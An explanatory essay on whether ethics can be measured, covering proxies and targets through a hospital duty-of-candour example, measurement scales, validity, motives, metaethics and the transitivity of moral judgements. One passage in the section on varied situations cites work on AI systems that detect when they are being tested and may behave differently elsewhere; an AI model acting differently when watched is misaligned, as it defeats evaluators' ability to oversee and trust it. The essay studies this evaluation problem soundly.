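# Whether Ethics Can Be Measured: Proxies and the Ethical Properties They Stand For

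## What a measure, a proxy and a target are

Ethical measurement is the attempt to put numbers on moral matters, such as how much good a charity does, how honest a person is, how fairly a company treats its workers, or how well an AI system judges right and wrong. Governments, psychologists, employers, donors and AI developers all attempt it. They rarely measure the moral quality itself, because nobody can observe honesty or fairness directly. Instead, they count something related that they can observe and infer the moral quality from it. Measurement theorists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied when that inference is sound.

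### The hospital and its letters

In an invented example, a hospital's managers want to know how honest the hospital is with patients after an error in their care. They cannot listen in on every conversation, so they count how often the hospital sends the patient a written explanation within ten days of a serious error. In one year staff recorded 120 serious errors, and the hospital sent an explanation on time in 90 of those cases, so the managers report a figure of 75 per cent.

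Honesty with patients is the *underlying property*, the ethical quality the managers want to know about. The 75 per cent is a *proxy*, something observable that they measure instead because they think it tracks honesty. Each letter is an *output*, a recorded product of somebody's work. An *outcome* is the difference the work makes to someone's life, such as when a patient learns that the surgeon damaged her bowel, understands why she is still in pain, and gets the right treatment. A letter can go out on day four and lead to no outcome if she cannot understand it or if it omits the one fact she needed.

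The proxy can score honesty too low or too high. A consultant who meets the family the same evening and tells them everything still fails if the letter goes out on day twelve, while a letter written to say as little as possible passes if it is on time. The proxy also leaves out errors that staff never recorded, so a ward that hides its mistakes may have a perfect score.

Suppose the board then publishes the figure beside those of neighbouring hospitals, or ties bonuses to it. The number has become a *target*, which is a proxy that affects someone's rewards, punishments or reputation. The formula is the same, but staff now have a reason unrelated to the patient to care about the letter.

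English hospitals work under a similar requirement. *Regulations for service providers and managers*, from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, reproduces the legal duty of candour. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the patient in person, give an account of all the known facts that is true to the best of its knowledge, apologise, and follow up in writing. It must start "as soon as reasonably practicable", but the regulation doesn't set a number of days.

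Compliance with a phrase like that is hard to count. In *Being Open and The Duty of Candour* (2022), West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust instead measures the share of incidents in which staff held the spoken conversation within ten working days, a standard it describes as a proxy for the legal phrase. The ten-day limit comes from an older national contract, which later dropped it. The trust tells staff that the figure "should absolutely not be seen as a target", and it gives a good reason for some delays: a patient who has just had a serious procedure may not be able to take in an apology or remember it. Yet the document's table of monitoring measures lists "Target = 100%" for the same figure.

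The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the warning is meant for clinicians who might treat ten days as time they are owed, while the 100 per cent figure is for managers who watch the total. But the trust covers the duty in its monthly performance report, so a clinician whose patient needs three weeks to recover now has a reason to hurry.

In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), some of the 261 respondents described the duty as a tick-box exercise, with impersonal template letters. Among patients and service users, 94 per cent disagreed that providers engage meaningfully and compassionately after an incident, compared with 27 per cent of health and care professionals. Respondents chose to take part, and only 48 were patients or service users, so the percentages are weak evidence about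 English hospitals at large. The comments are more informative, because they describe staff who complete the required steps without the candour those steps were meant to secure.

### What arithmetic the number allows

The kind of scale a measure uses determines whether it makes sense for managers to average its scores, subtract last year's score from this year's, or say that one hospital is twice as good as another.

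Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, introduced the classification of scales that most people still learn. A British scientific committee appointed in 1932 had argued for seven years, without agreement, over whether anyone could measure human sensation. One member held that quantitative laws of sensation were meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add one sensation to another. People raise much the same objection to measuring honesty. Stevens replied by defining measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and then asking what the rules are. He thought many properties could be measured well even though they can't be physically added, as weights can. He sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

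On an *ordinal scale*, only order has meaning. Places in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, so averaging places is risky. If one team takes places 1 and 4 and another takes 2 and 3, both average 2.5. Relabelling the places 1, 2, 3 and 10 keeps the order but changes the averages to 5.5 and 2.5, so the tie depended on the labels. Relabelling does not change who holds the median place, because the order stays the same.

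Celsius is an *interval scale*, which means that differences between readings, and ratios of those differences, are meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). Replacing each reading x with ax + b, where a is positive, loses no information. Averages and standard deviations are meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios of the readings themselves are not, because the zero is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60°C, which is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees.

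Weight is measured on a *ratio scale* because it has a true zero. The only way to change the scale without losing information is to multiply by a positive constant, as in converting kilograms to pounds, so ten kilograms is twice five kilograms in any unit. Statements such as "twice as much" and "30 per cent less" can therefore be taken literally.

The hospital's figure is one count divided by another, and it too has a true zero. A hospital at 80 per cent has sent prompt letters in twice the share of cases as a hospital at 40 per cent. But it is not necessarily twice as honest, and the difference in honesty between hospitals at 40 and 60 per cent is not necessarily the same as between hospitals at 60 and 80. If degrees of honesty can only be ranked, no refinement of the letter count will make it a measure of how much more honest one hospital is than another.

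Asking patients directly does not solve this problem. Suppose the hospital has them rate the honesty of staff from 1 to 7. As the Stanford entry points out about ratings of agreement, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. If two patients on one ward both answer 4, and two on another answer 1 and 6, the first ward has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But if a 6 reflects a much better experience than the number suggests, and should count as 9, the second ward has the higher average, 5 to 4. The ranking of the wards therefore depends on the distances between ratings, which nobody has established.

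Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and asked only for caution about the conclusions. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use his scheme, for instance to guide the design of statistical software, have never dealt with the classical criticisms of it and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. They object to using the scheme as a rulebook for analysts. Even if they are right, calling something "twice as honest" still requires saying what zero honesty would be.

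Many ethical concepts have several dimensions, which further complicates measurement. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that a person's welfare might combine pleasure on a ratio scale, satisfied preferences on an interval scale and the contemplation of beauty on an ordinal scale. Candour in the hospital could easily be similar, since promptness is measured in days, while explanations can perhaps only be ranked as more or less full. Combining the two means either discarding information about the days or inventing distances between the explanations, and Hedden and Nebel regard both as problematic on their face.

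### Two accounts of validity

A measure can have a good scale and still measure the wrong thing. Specialists call a measure *valid* if it measures the right thing, but they disagree about what that means.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a warmer room makes the mercury rise. For the letter count to meet them, the hospital's honesty would have to exist as more than a way of speaking, and greater honesty would have to cause the hospital to send more letters promptly.

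Suppose the hospital buys software that posts a template letter on day nine. The share rises from 75 to 98 per cent without any change in honesty. Correlation with honesty does not make the measure valid either. If well-funded hospitals happen to be more honest and also employ more clerks, the share of letters will be higher at more honest hospitals, but only because they have more clerks. Borsboom and colleagues make causation central for this sort of reason, and criticise the prevailing theory for focusing on correlation.

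The rival account is the official one in American testing. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three professional associations, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends including both interpretation and use in the definition because people design tests for particular contexts, so researchers should check whether a test is adequate for its purpose. The definition may change, since AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people responsible for revising the 2014 edition.

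On this account, the letter count can be valid only for a particular purpose. It may be good evidence that the correspondence office keeps up with its work, which is all a manager needs to know when deciding whether to hire another clerk. It is much weaker evidence that this hospital is more honest than the one in the next town, though a patient choosing between them would naturally read it that way.

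A definition of validity that covers both what a score reveals and whether anyone should act on it arguably confuses two separate questions. But a definition that depends on whether the attribute exists is awkward in ethics, where people often dispute its existence. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) quotes both definitions and concludes that, if validity comes in degrees and depends on the use, one should ask whether a measure is valid enough for the purpose and whether its users understand its shortcomings and can manage them.

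That seems the better working notion for anyone who has to build or judge such a measure. The causal question is still worth asking as a test of the evidence. Tracing the steps by which greater honesty at the hospital would change the score tends to show what the score leaves out (whether the letters are true, the errors nobody recorded) and what else affects it (clerks, software, a postal strike).

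### A trait or an index

On the causal account, a property causes its signs. Psychologists usually think of traits this way, and tests of character mostly rest on the same assumption. An outgoing temperament leads someone to talk to strangers, accept invitations and tick "agree" on a questionnaire, and these signs occur together because they share a cause. Statisticians call this a reflective model.

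For socioeconomic status, the causal direction is reversed. Sun and Schwitzgebel explain that researchers typically construct it from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. A pay rise raises a person's status, but status is not a separate thing that raises both salary and education. Statisticians call this kind of index formative because it summarises its components without causing them. The components need not correlate.

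Moral goodness could be a single disposition that produces compassion, honesty and fairness, or "overall goodness" could just be a name for their total. Sun and Schwitzgebel leave the question open. If it is a total, we might be unable to infer anything about a person's compassion from their honesty, but both would still count. A utilitarian can likewise add up the good and bad consequences of someone's conduct without claiming anything about dispositions.

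The distinction matters because removing one question from a long test of a trait makes the score a little noisier, while removing wealth from socioeconomic status produces a different index. A good statistical fit doesn't show which kind of measure it is, because a series of coin tosses, recorded as if they were answers to test questions, can fit a standard one-trait model well.

The difference matters for the hospital once money is involved. Someone could define candour as an index of the things the law lists: the conversation in person, the true account, the apology and the written follow-up. A letter is then part of candour, and a hospital that sends more letters has, to that extent, more candour. If candour is instead a disposition of the staff to be honest, which shows in letters among other things, then paying for letters increases their number without making the staff more honest.

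Any ethical measure raises three questions. Can the property be represented by numbers, and on what kind of scale? Does the proxy track the property well enough for its intended use? Will it still do so when people are rewarded for the score? The third question is separate because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The hospital's letter count might rank its wards quite fairly in the year before the bonus and badly in the year after, even with the same formula and the same ten days.

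## Deciding which ethical property is to be measured

Five managers at the hospital could agree that they want to know how honest it is and still mean five different things. One cares about consequences and wants patients to end up knowing what happened to them. Another cares about compliance with rules and wants the hospital to meet its legal duty. A third is interested in motives, and wonders whether staff tell the truth for the patient's sake or to avoid a lawsuit. A fourth is interested in character, and wonders whether staff would still tell the truth if a lie were safe. A fifth is interested in relations, and wonders whether patients can rely on what they hear. These properties get harder to observe in roughly that order. The managers have to choose before they count anything, because good evidence about one property may have little bearing on another.

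### From consequences to trust

Consequences are events in the world, so other people can look for them. The hospital could contact patients after six months and count how many understood what had gone wrong and got the right treatment. That count would leave out anything that happened later, and it would credit the hospital with patients who would have learned the truth from their family doctor anyway. A consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, would ideally count every good and bad effect, but nobody has a complete list of them, so a real count covers a few selected effects.

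Compliance is sometimes easier to count than consequences, at least when a rule names an act and a deadline. Keeping the right rules may be the property that a deontologist, who judges conduct by duties, wants to measure, but for a consequentialist it is a proxy for good consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right (standards) from principles that help people decide what to do (guides), and illustrates the difference with advice about shares. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but doesn't help an investor decide what to do on a given morning, while "have a diversified portfolio" is more helpful. The hospital's ten-day rule is a guide, and a count of compliance does not show the cases where following it defeats its purpose.

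Evaluators cannot observe motives. They can record the reasons people give and watch what people do when incentives change, but people lie about their reasons and are often wrong about them.

Character is a settled disposition, so it includes how a person would act in situations they have not faced. Past honest acts are evidence of character, but their number also depends on opportunity. A nurse who has never made a serious error, for example, has never had the chance to admit one. Someone inactive for a whole lifetime would have no honest acts to count, yet Aristotle remarks in *Nicomachean Ethics* that such a person can apparently possess virtue, as can someone who is asleep.

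Trust and respect exist between people, so examining one party isn't enough. A questionnaire can establish whether patients trust a hospital but not whether they are right to, since a hospital that hides its errors well might score very highly.

### The shopkeeper's prices

The classic example of good conduct from the wrong motive comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, which is also good business in a busy market. Kant concludes that the customers are served honestly, but that this is not enough reason to believe the shopkeeper acted from duty or from principles of honesty, since his own advantage required the same prices.

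Two shops may charge the same fair prices even though only one owner would still do so at a loss. If their ledgers have the same entries, any formula that uses only the ledger must give both owners the same score. If the owners differ in honesty, that score is wrong about at least one of them, and a better formula cannot help because the ledgers don't record the difference. The underdetermination argument is that the same record of outputs is compatible with different ethical facts.

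Kant regarded the shopkeeper as the easy case. He found it harder to identify the motive of someone who does their duty and also enjoys it, like the person who delights in making others happy. He also held that experience can never show with complete certainty whether even one act rested on moral grounds alone. Introspection doesn't settle it either, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, so even the shopkeeper's sincere answer would not be proof. But Kant's claim is about certainty, and the prospects for measuring motives are better than he makes them sound, because someone building a measure usually needs only evidence that makes one explanation likelier than another.

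In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly separates two properties that the example treats as one. An act's moral *desirability* is how right or wrong it is, and its moral *worth* is how much credit or blame the agent deserves for it. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one from compassion and the other on her accountant's advice, the gifts are equally desirable but differ in worth. A measure of the good that donations do should therefore score the two alike, while a measure of generosity should score them differently.

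On Arpaly's account, people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't realize they are doing so. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft from Jim's owner, resolves to turn him in, and finds that he can't. On one reading of the novel, which Arpaly defends, Huck can't do it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he attributes his failure to weakness. If a researcher had asked Huck to rate his own conduct, he would have given himself a low mark for an act that deserved credit. Interviews can therefore fail to measure motives even when people answer candidly, because people can be wrong about why they acted.

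### Goods that depend on what would have happened

In his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, and again in *Restating the claims*, the philosopher Philip Pettit extends the difficulty from motives to circumstances that may never arise. Love, honesty and respect each involve what Pettit calls a thin benefit: care, truth-telling, or the restraint of leaving someone free to make their own choices. To respect someone, you must show restraint and also be disposed to show it if things were different, for example if they chose something you dislike. Loyalty is similar, because a real friend and a fair-weather friend behave alike when things are going well.

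Two hypothetical employers have each gone ten years without dismissing anyone over politics. The first would never think of doing so. The second would dismiss anyone who joined a certain party, but nobody has. The number of political dismissals is zero for both, but on Pettit's view only the first employer's staff enjoy respect, and the second's staff have merely been lucky.

Pettit holds that even very improbable circumstances like these matter as much as probable ones. When nature decides what happens to us, we want harm to be improbable, which is why we accept vaccination. But when another person decides, we want to be secure against their will, so we are glad of the law's protection even among people who wish us well. Similarly, a lover whose care would stop if you gained weight is defective as a lover even if you never gain any.

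That is the most disputable step. One could instead hold that we value loyalty because it makes help more likely. Past behaviour would then be a reasonable basis for an estimate, and remote possibilities would count for little. Andrić, in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019), argues that the theory Pettit builds on robust goods implies very implausible judgements about value. But the measurement problem doesn't depend on Pettit being right about remote cases. Somebody may join that party next year, and the staff can't tell from ten years of zeros what the second employer will do then.

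A bad record can also mislead. Pettit allows that a person may have the disposition and still fail to deliver the benefit, either because something more important took priority or because they could not act at the time. One example is a doctor who delays an apology until the patient can take it in.

Pettit thinks the law should ideally back up respect, whereas love has to remain voluntary. So respect, at least, can be assessed from public facts, such as whether a contract allows dismissal for political activity and whether a sacked worker can appeal. These facts are better evidence of the staff's security than the number of past dismissals.

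### If only effects matter

A consequentialist may reply that the two shops deserve the same score because the child pays a fair price in both, whatever the owners' motives. Mill, in *What Utilitarianism Is*, holds that someone who saves another from drowning does what is right whether they act from duty or in hope of payment.

Mill's answer, that motive does not affect the morality of an act, is adequate for some purposes. A donor choosing between two malaria charities wants to know how many children each protects, and can ignore whether a director is vain. But Mill applies this answer only to acts. He says in the same passage that motive matters a great deal to the worth of the agent, and later that a right action does not necessarily indicate a virtuous character. His answer therefore does not support a consultancy that sells a ranking of shopkeepers by honesty, because the ranking rates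 their character.

The ledger also records outputs, but a consequentialist needs to know their effects. If the child could have bought the same bread at the same price next door, the shopkeeper's fairness may have made no difference to her.

Motives also matter to future effects. Kant describes conformity to the moral law without a moral ground as "contingent and precarious", because other motives produce right actions only now and then. The prudent shopkeeper deals fairly as long as the market is busy. An official deciding whom to license for the next ten years therefore has a consequentialist reason to ask why prices are fair today.

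In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver extends consequentialism to character and argues that a virtue is a trait that systematically produces good consequences. As *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* explains, virtues on this view don't require good motives or intentions. An evaluator could then come much closer to observing character, but would still have to show that the good results came from the trait and not from luck or regulation.

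A thought experiment from Arpaly supports the opposite view. In it, an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right acts. The shopkeeper's fair prices still look accidental, because his reasons for charging them have nothing to do with what makes them fair. Readers who share that reaction will treat a reliable record as evidence of honesty at most, while those who don't can treat it as honesty itself, which leaves a much smaller gap between the record and the property.

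### Whether varied situations reveal dispositions

Mill also thought that good actions are, in the long run, the best proof of a good character. This suggests a more practical reply to the underdetermination argument, which is to observe people in more kinds of situation. Arpaly's essay opens with a case where that would work. After her first affair ends, Emma Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she loses interest in charity when her next affair begins. Someone who visited only during her charitable period would think highly of her, and a later visit would correct that impression.

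The choice of occasion matters more than the number of observations. For example, suppose that half of all shopkeepers are honest and half merely prudent, and that both kinds always charge local customers fairly. After a thousand fair sales to locals, the chance that a given shopkeeper is honest is still 50 per cent. Now suppose that 95 per cent of honest shopkeepers and 30 per cent of prudent ones charge a fair price to a tourist who will never return. A single fair sale to a tourist raises the chance of honesty to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. A second, if independent of the first, raises it to 91 per cent.

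If prudent shopkeepers suspect that the tourist is an inspector, however, they too will charge fairly 95 per cent of the time, and the test is useless. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* for AI systems that can detect signs of being tested: a finite set of behavioural tests can put limits on behaviour in the tested setting, but systems that pass equally well may behave differently elsewhere.

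Some inner properties are also much easier to infer from behaviour than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) examined simulated agents classified by the nine moral types of the game Dungeons & Dragons, which cross good, neutral and evil with lawful, neutral and chaotic. The agents' actions revealed 97 per cent of the information about their motivations (1.95 of 2.00 bits, where two bits is the uncertainty in a choice among four equally likely options), but only 16.3 per cent of the information about their moral type (0.52 of 3.17 bits). Neutral agents were especially hard to classify, and good ones were unexpectedly ambiguous. The percentages don't carry over to people, since these were simulated agents sorted by a game's categories. But someone who can easily see that a shopkeeper wants profit may still struggle to tell what he would refuse to do for it, and the gap in the results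 suggests that a method that succeeds at identifying goals shouldn't be assumed to identify moral stance as well.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes tests for AI systems that deliberately change the conditions and include explicit controls. In the shop, the same customer would buy the same goods twice, once when word of an unfair price could spread and once when it could not. A control visit would vary something irrelevant, such as the weather. If the price differed only when discovery was impossible, that would be good evidence of prudence.

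Varied situations reveal dispositions to the extent that someone can arrange those situations. A hospital can't injure a patient to find out whether its surgeons would own up. And if Pettit is right about respect, nobody would think to test some of the circumstances that matter.

### What a moral score could be a score of

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether the shopkeeper is honest. On several views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether any are true, that assumption needs revising or is false.

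*Moral realists* hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, an honesty score can be accurate or inaccurate, much as a thermometer reading can, and the demand by Borsboom and colleagues that a measured attribute exist can at least be met. But realism does not provide a way to measure honesty. Two realists may disagree about whether it is dishonest for a doctor to withhold a bleak prognosis from a patient who asked not to hear it, and each will think the other's scale scores the case wrongly.

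*Moral relativists* think that what is right or wrong, and not just what people believe about it, differs between groups. Sun and Schwitzgebel find moderate versions of this view plausible, and give as examples the age of sexual consent, which is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey, and standards of generosity towards neighbours and kin. If relativists are right, anyone reporting a score has to say which group's standard it uses. Suppose one village expects families to share a tenth of the harvest and another expects a quarter. If 80 per cent of families meet the standard in the first village and 60 per cent in the second, the first is not necessarily more generous, because the second expects more. Sun and Schwitzgebel add that judges are more likely to apply the wrong standard the more distant they are from the people they assess. This is a reason to use knowledgeable local raters rather than one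 checklist for everybody.

*Moral particularists* deny that moral judgement depends on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it. *Moral Particularism* bases the case on the *holism of reasons*, the idea that the same feature can make one act better, make another worse and make no difference to a third. For example, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

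This is a direct problem for scoring sheets. Awarding three points for telling the truth makes sense only if truth-telling always improves an act by the same amount. If someone tells a truth purely to hurt, its being true may be part of what makes the remark cruel, yet it still earns three points. The designer can add an exception for such cases, but particularists expect that there will always be more exceptions to add.

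Particularists usually accept, as do most parties to the debate, that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In principle, then, some function links complete descriptions of cases to moral verdicts. As the 2016 Stanford entry explains, this function would be massively disjunctive, full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. It would also be far too long for a scoring sheet. Holism does allow that some features might happen to count the same way every time. A scoring sheet restricted to those features would escape the objection, and for the rest a particularist could ask experienced judges to rate whole cases.

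*Moral sceptics*, as the term is used here, hold that there are no moral facts. If they are right, no score can show that anyone is honest in a morally good way. Sun and Schwitzgebel reject the most extreme forms of scepticism, relativism and particularism, on which even genocide would not warrant universal condemnation. But they point out that even if scepticism is correct, a measure could capture something general about a person's character relative to an assumed moral viewpoint.

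### Agreement with a stated standard

People can agree on what a proxy measures whatever their metaethics. Suppose a report states that a hospital met every part of the duty of candour in 75 per cent of serious incidents. A realist, a relativist and a sceptic can check the records and agree that the figure is correct. To conclude that the hospital is fairly honest, the report needs a further premise, that honesty with patients consists in meeting the duty, or at least reliably goes with it. The records are no evidence for that premise, so it has to be argued for separately, and readers who reject it can accept every figure and still deny the conclusion.

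Conforming to a moral standard is different from being good, and the difference is easiest to see when the standard is bad. In Huckleberry Finn's society, helping a slave escape counted as stealing. A careful researcher, using trained raters with excellent agreement between them, could have measured how well people conformed to that code, and Huck would have scored badly. His score would have been an accurate measure of conformity, but no reason to think worse of him. Similarly, an AI system can agree with a set of approved answers without being right about ethics.

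Agreement with a standard can still be worth measuring. A regulator may need exactly that, and when the standard is published, people who think it mistaken can see what to criticize. But a measure is misleading when its title makes a different claim from the one it was built to support, as when an "integrity index" records how many staff have signed the code of conduct.

Once the property is chosen, the next question is how precisely to state it. Aristotle observes that what is noble and just varies widely, and that even good things harm some people, since wealth has ruined some and courage others. He concludes that ethics should be content with truth "sketchily and in outline", and that an educated person looks for only as much accuracy as the subject permits. He thinks accepting merely persuasive arguments from a mathematician is as mistaken as demanding too much accuracy in ethics, so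 the passage does not rule out measuring ethical matters, though people sometimes quote it as a reason not to. The number of letters a hospital posted within ten days can be counted exactly, and the managers should get it right. The hospital's honesty may allow no more precise statement than "more than it was before the new director came", and a figure of 75.3 per cent would not make it more exact.

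## Checking whether moral qualities have an order and a common scale

Saying that a hospital is "more honest than before" avoids false precision, but it still assumes that degrees of honesty can be ordered. Ranking hospitals in a league table assumes that every hospital has a place in that order. Adding honesty to kindness in a formula also assumes that a gain in one is worth a definite amount of the other. Degrees of honesty could have an order even if honesty and kindness had no common unit, so each assumption needs its own check.

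### What an order requires

Suppose a researcher wants to number acts so that the more wrong an act is, the higher its number. The acts must then meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that, for any two acts, either one is more wrong than the other or they are equally wrong. *Transitivity* requires, for example, that if lying to a patient is at least as wrong as ignoring her, and ignoring her is at least as wrong as keeping her waiting, then lying to her is at least as wrong as keeping her waiting.

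Both conditions are necessary because numbers can always be compared and never form a circle, even when this isn't true of the acts. If two acts can't be ranked and aren't equally wrong, any numbers we give them will still rank one above the other or make them equal. If three acts form a circle, each worse than the next, no numbers fit, because the first would need a higher number than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. When both conditions hold, we can number a finite list by counting, for each act, how many acts on the list it is at least as wrong as. The result is an ordinal scale, so the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats transitivity as a minimal condition for weighing moral values and tests language models for it.

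A procedure that looks reasonable can violate transitivity. Suppose the hospital ranks three wards on honesty, kindness and promptness, and counts one ward as better than another if it ranks higher on at least two of these qualities.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| Kindness | Oak | Pine | Elm |
| Promptness | Pine | Elm | Oak |

Elm beats Oak on honesty and promptness, Oak beats Pine on honesty and kindness, and Pine beats Elm on kindness and promptness. Each quality gives a consistent order on its own, but ranking each pair by who wins on more qualities produces a cycle, which no overall score can represent.

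In that case the managers can blame the procedure, but the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels think that some circles come from morality itself. Their best-known examples start with something like a year of agony. Two years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, four years of slightly milder pain than that seem worse again, and so on, down to a mild headache that lasts for an immense time. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the agony, which many people cannot believe. *Intransitive Ethics* follows Temkin and Rachels in arguing that any minimally plausible ethical theory produces circles like this. It also answers the suspicion that the examples are only a version of the puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) reaches a related conclusion, that rational choice requires transitivity only in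 some cases.

The classic defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the money. This is a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but it is less clearly relevant to whether three acts could form a cycle in which each is more wrong than the next, since nobody is trading the acts. Hedden and Nebel side with the orthodox view that every comparative, including "better", is transitive and complete, though they don't argue for it at length.

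*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that if people's rankings are mostly transitive, with some mistakes, then the best explanation of any particular circular ranking is a mistake. This would hold even if morality contained real circles, because nobody could tell them apart from the errors. The argument depends on people's rankings being mostly transitive, which researchers can test.

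### Twenty-eight people and three models

The test is difficult because people don't always give the same answer, so someone whose choices form a circle may just have made a mistake. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether each person's pattern of choices, including its variability, could have come from transitive preferences. Participants compared short descriptions of different kinds of wrongdoing, such as breaches of loyalty or fairness, and picked the worse one. The researchers compared three models.

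The *weak utility model* assumes that a person has a single fixed ranking and sometimes answers against it by mistake. It requires only that, for each pair, the person picks the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. A stricter variant allows few mistakes. Wasson and colleagues set the limit at one answer in ten when they borrowed the design. The *general random utility model* instead assumes that a person has several rankings, each transitive, and answers from one or another depending on mood or context.

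A person's choices can fit the weak utility model but not the random model, or the reverse. Suppose someone picks lying over theft as the worse wrong 80 per cent of the time, and theft over betrayal 80 per cent of the time. If each answer comes from some transitive ranking, at most 20 per cent of the rankings put lying below theft and at most 20 per cent put theft below betrayal. At least 60 per cent must then have lying above theft above betrayal, so the person should pick lying over betrayal at least 60 per cent of the time. The weak utility model requires only 50 per cent, so someone who does so 55 per cent of the time fits it but not the random model. Someone who switches evenly between the rankings lying–theft–betrayal, theft–betrayal–lying and betrayal–lying–theft fits the random model but not the weak one, because their most frequent choices form a cycle.

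The data of all 28 participants were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model, but the strict variant fit poorly. The data best supported the random utility model, in which people's moral preferences are transitive but uncertain.

Twenty-eight people is a small group, but passing the weak model is hard to do by chance when the list of wrongs is long. With three wrongs, there are eight possible patterns of majority choice and six of them are transitive, so a person answering at random would usually pass. With seven wrongs, the number in the design Wasson and colleagues used, there are 21 pairs and about 2.1 million patterns. Only 5,040 of those patterns are transitive, or roughly one in 416.

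Other studies also find some structure in moral judgements. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found that people's judgements were coherent even when they had to balance two conflicting values. But *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can fully reverse when researchers change the task, and suggests that people at least sometimes construct these judgements on the spot. Both findings could be true, because a person may rank consistently within each task but in a different order from one task to another. In that case, a researcher who uses only one method will find a clean order and be unable to tell that it depends partly on the method.

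For anyone building a measure, the failure of the strict variant may matter most. One person's single answer about which of two wrongs is worse is noisy, so it helps to ask more than once and in more than one way. Pooling the answers can also mislead, since Wasson and colleagues found that averaging a language model's answers could produce a neat ranking that matched none of the separate sets. Regenwetter and colleagues also found extreme differences between individuals. Wasson and colleagues report that participants agreed more about the ends of the list, where most ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad.

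All this concerns the order of people's judgements, which can be consistent and still mistaken. Huckleberry Finn, for example, applied a consistent but mistaken moral code when he condemned himself for helping Jim escape slavery.

### How a prank came out worse than a war crime

Asking people to compare acts in pairs is slow, so moral psychologists usually ask for ratings instead. Participants read about an act and mark how wrong it is on a scale with labelled points, often called a Likert scale. These ratings can be badly misleading. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people's ratings made a humiliating prank appear at least as immoral as an internationally recognised war crime involving murder.

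Participants need not have believed that the prank was at least as wrong as the war crime. Chituc (2025), who co-wrote the paper, explains that a person who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house, because "big" means big for a dog. Similarly, someone who reads only about the prank seems to compare it with other pranks and find it extremely cruel, while someone who reads only about the war crime seems to compare it with other atrocities. Both may mark "very wrong", but they are using different standards, so comparing the average ratings doesn't show which act people think is worse. When the same people rated both acts together, they rated the war crime as worse.

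*Magnitude estimation* removed the problem. In this method, which Stevens did much to develop for sensations such as loudness, the researcher assigns a number, perhaps 10, to a benchmark. Participants then rate other things in proportion, so an act twice as wrong as the benchmark gets 20 and an act half as wrong gets 5. With an explicit moral benchmark, people rated the war crime as worse whether they saw the two acts together or apart. The problem therefore came from the lack of a benchmark, not from an inability to distinguish minor wrongs from serious ones.

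This affects published findings as well as contrived ones. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, and one gets home safely while the other kills a child. Kneer and Machery note in *No luck for moral luck* that philosophers and psychologists often assume people judge such lucky and unlucky agents differently. Much of the large literature on this question is based on ratings. The prank paper re-examined a recent study of moral luck using magnitude estimation, and the results supported essentially the opposite conclusion. Readers of the original study would have had no warning, because a rating scale looks fine when no extreme case, such as a war crime, is included for comparison.

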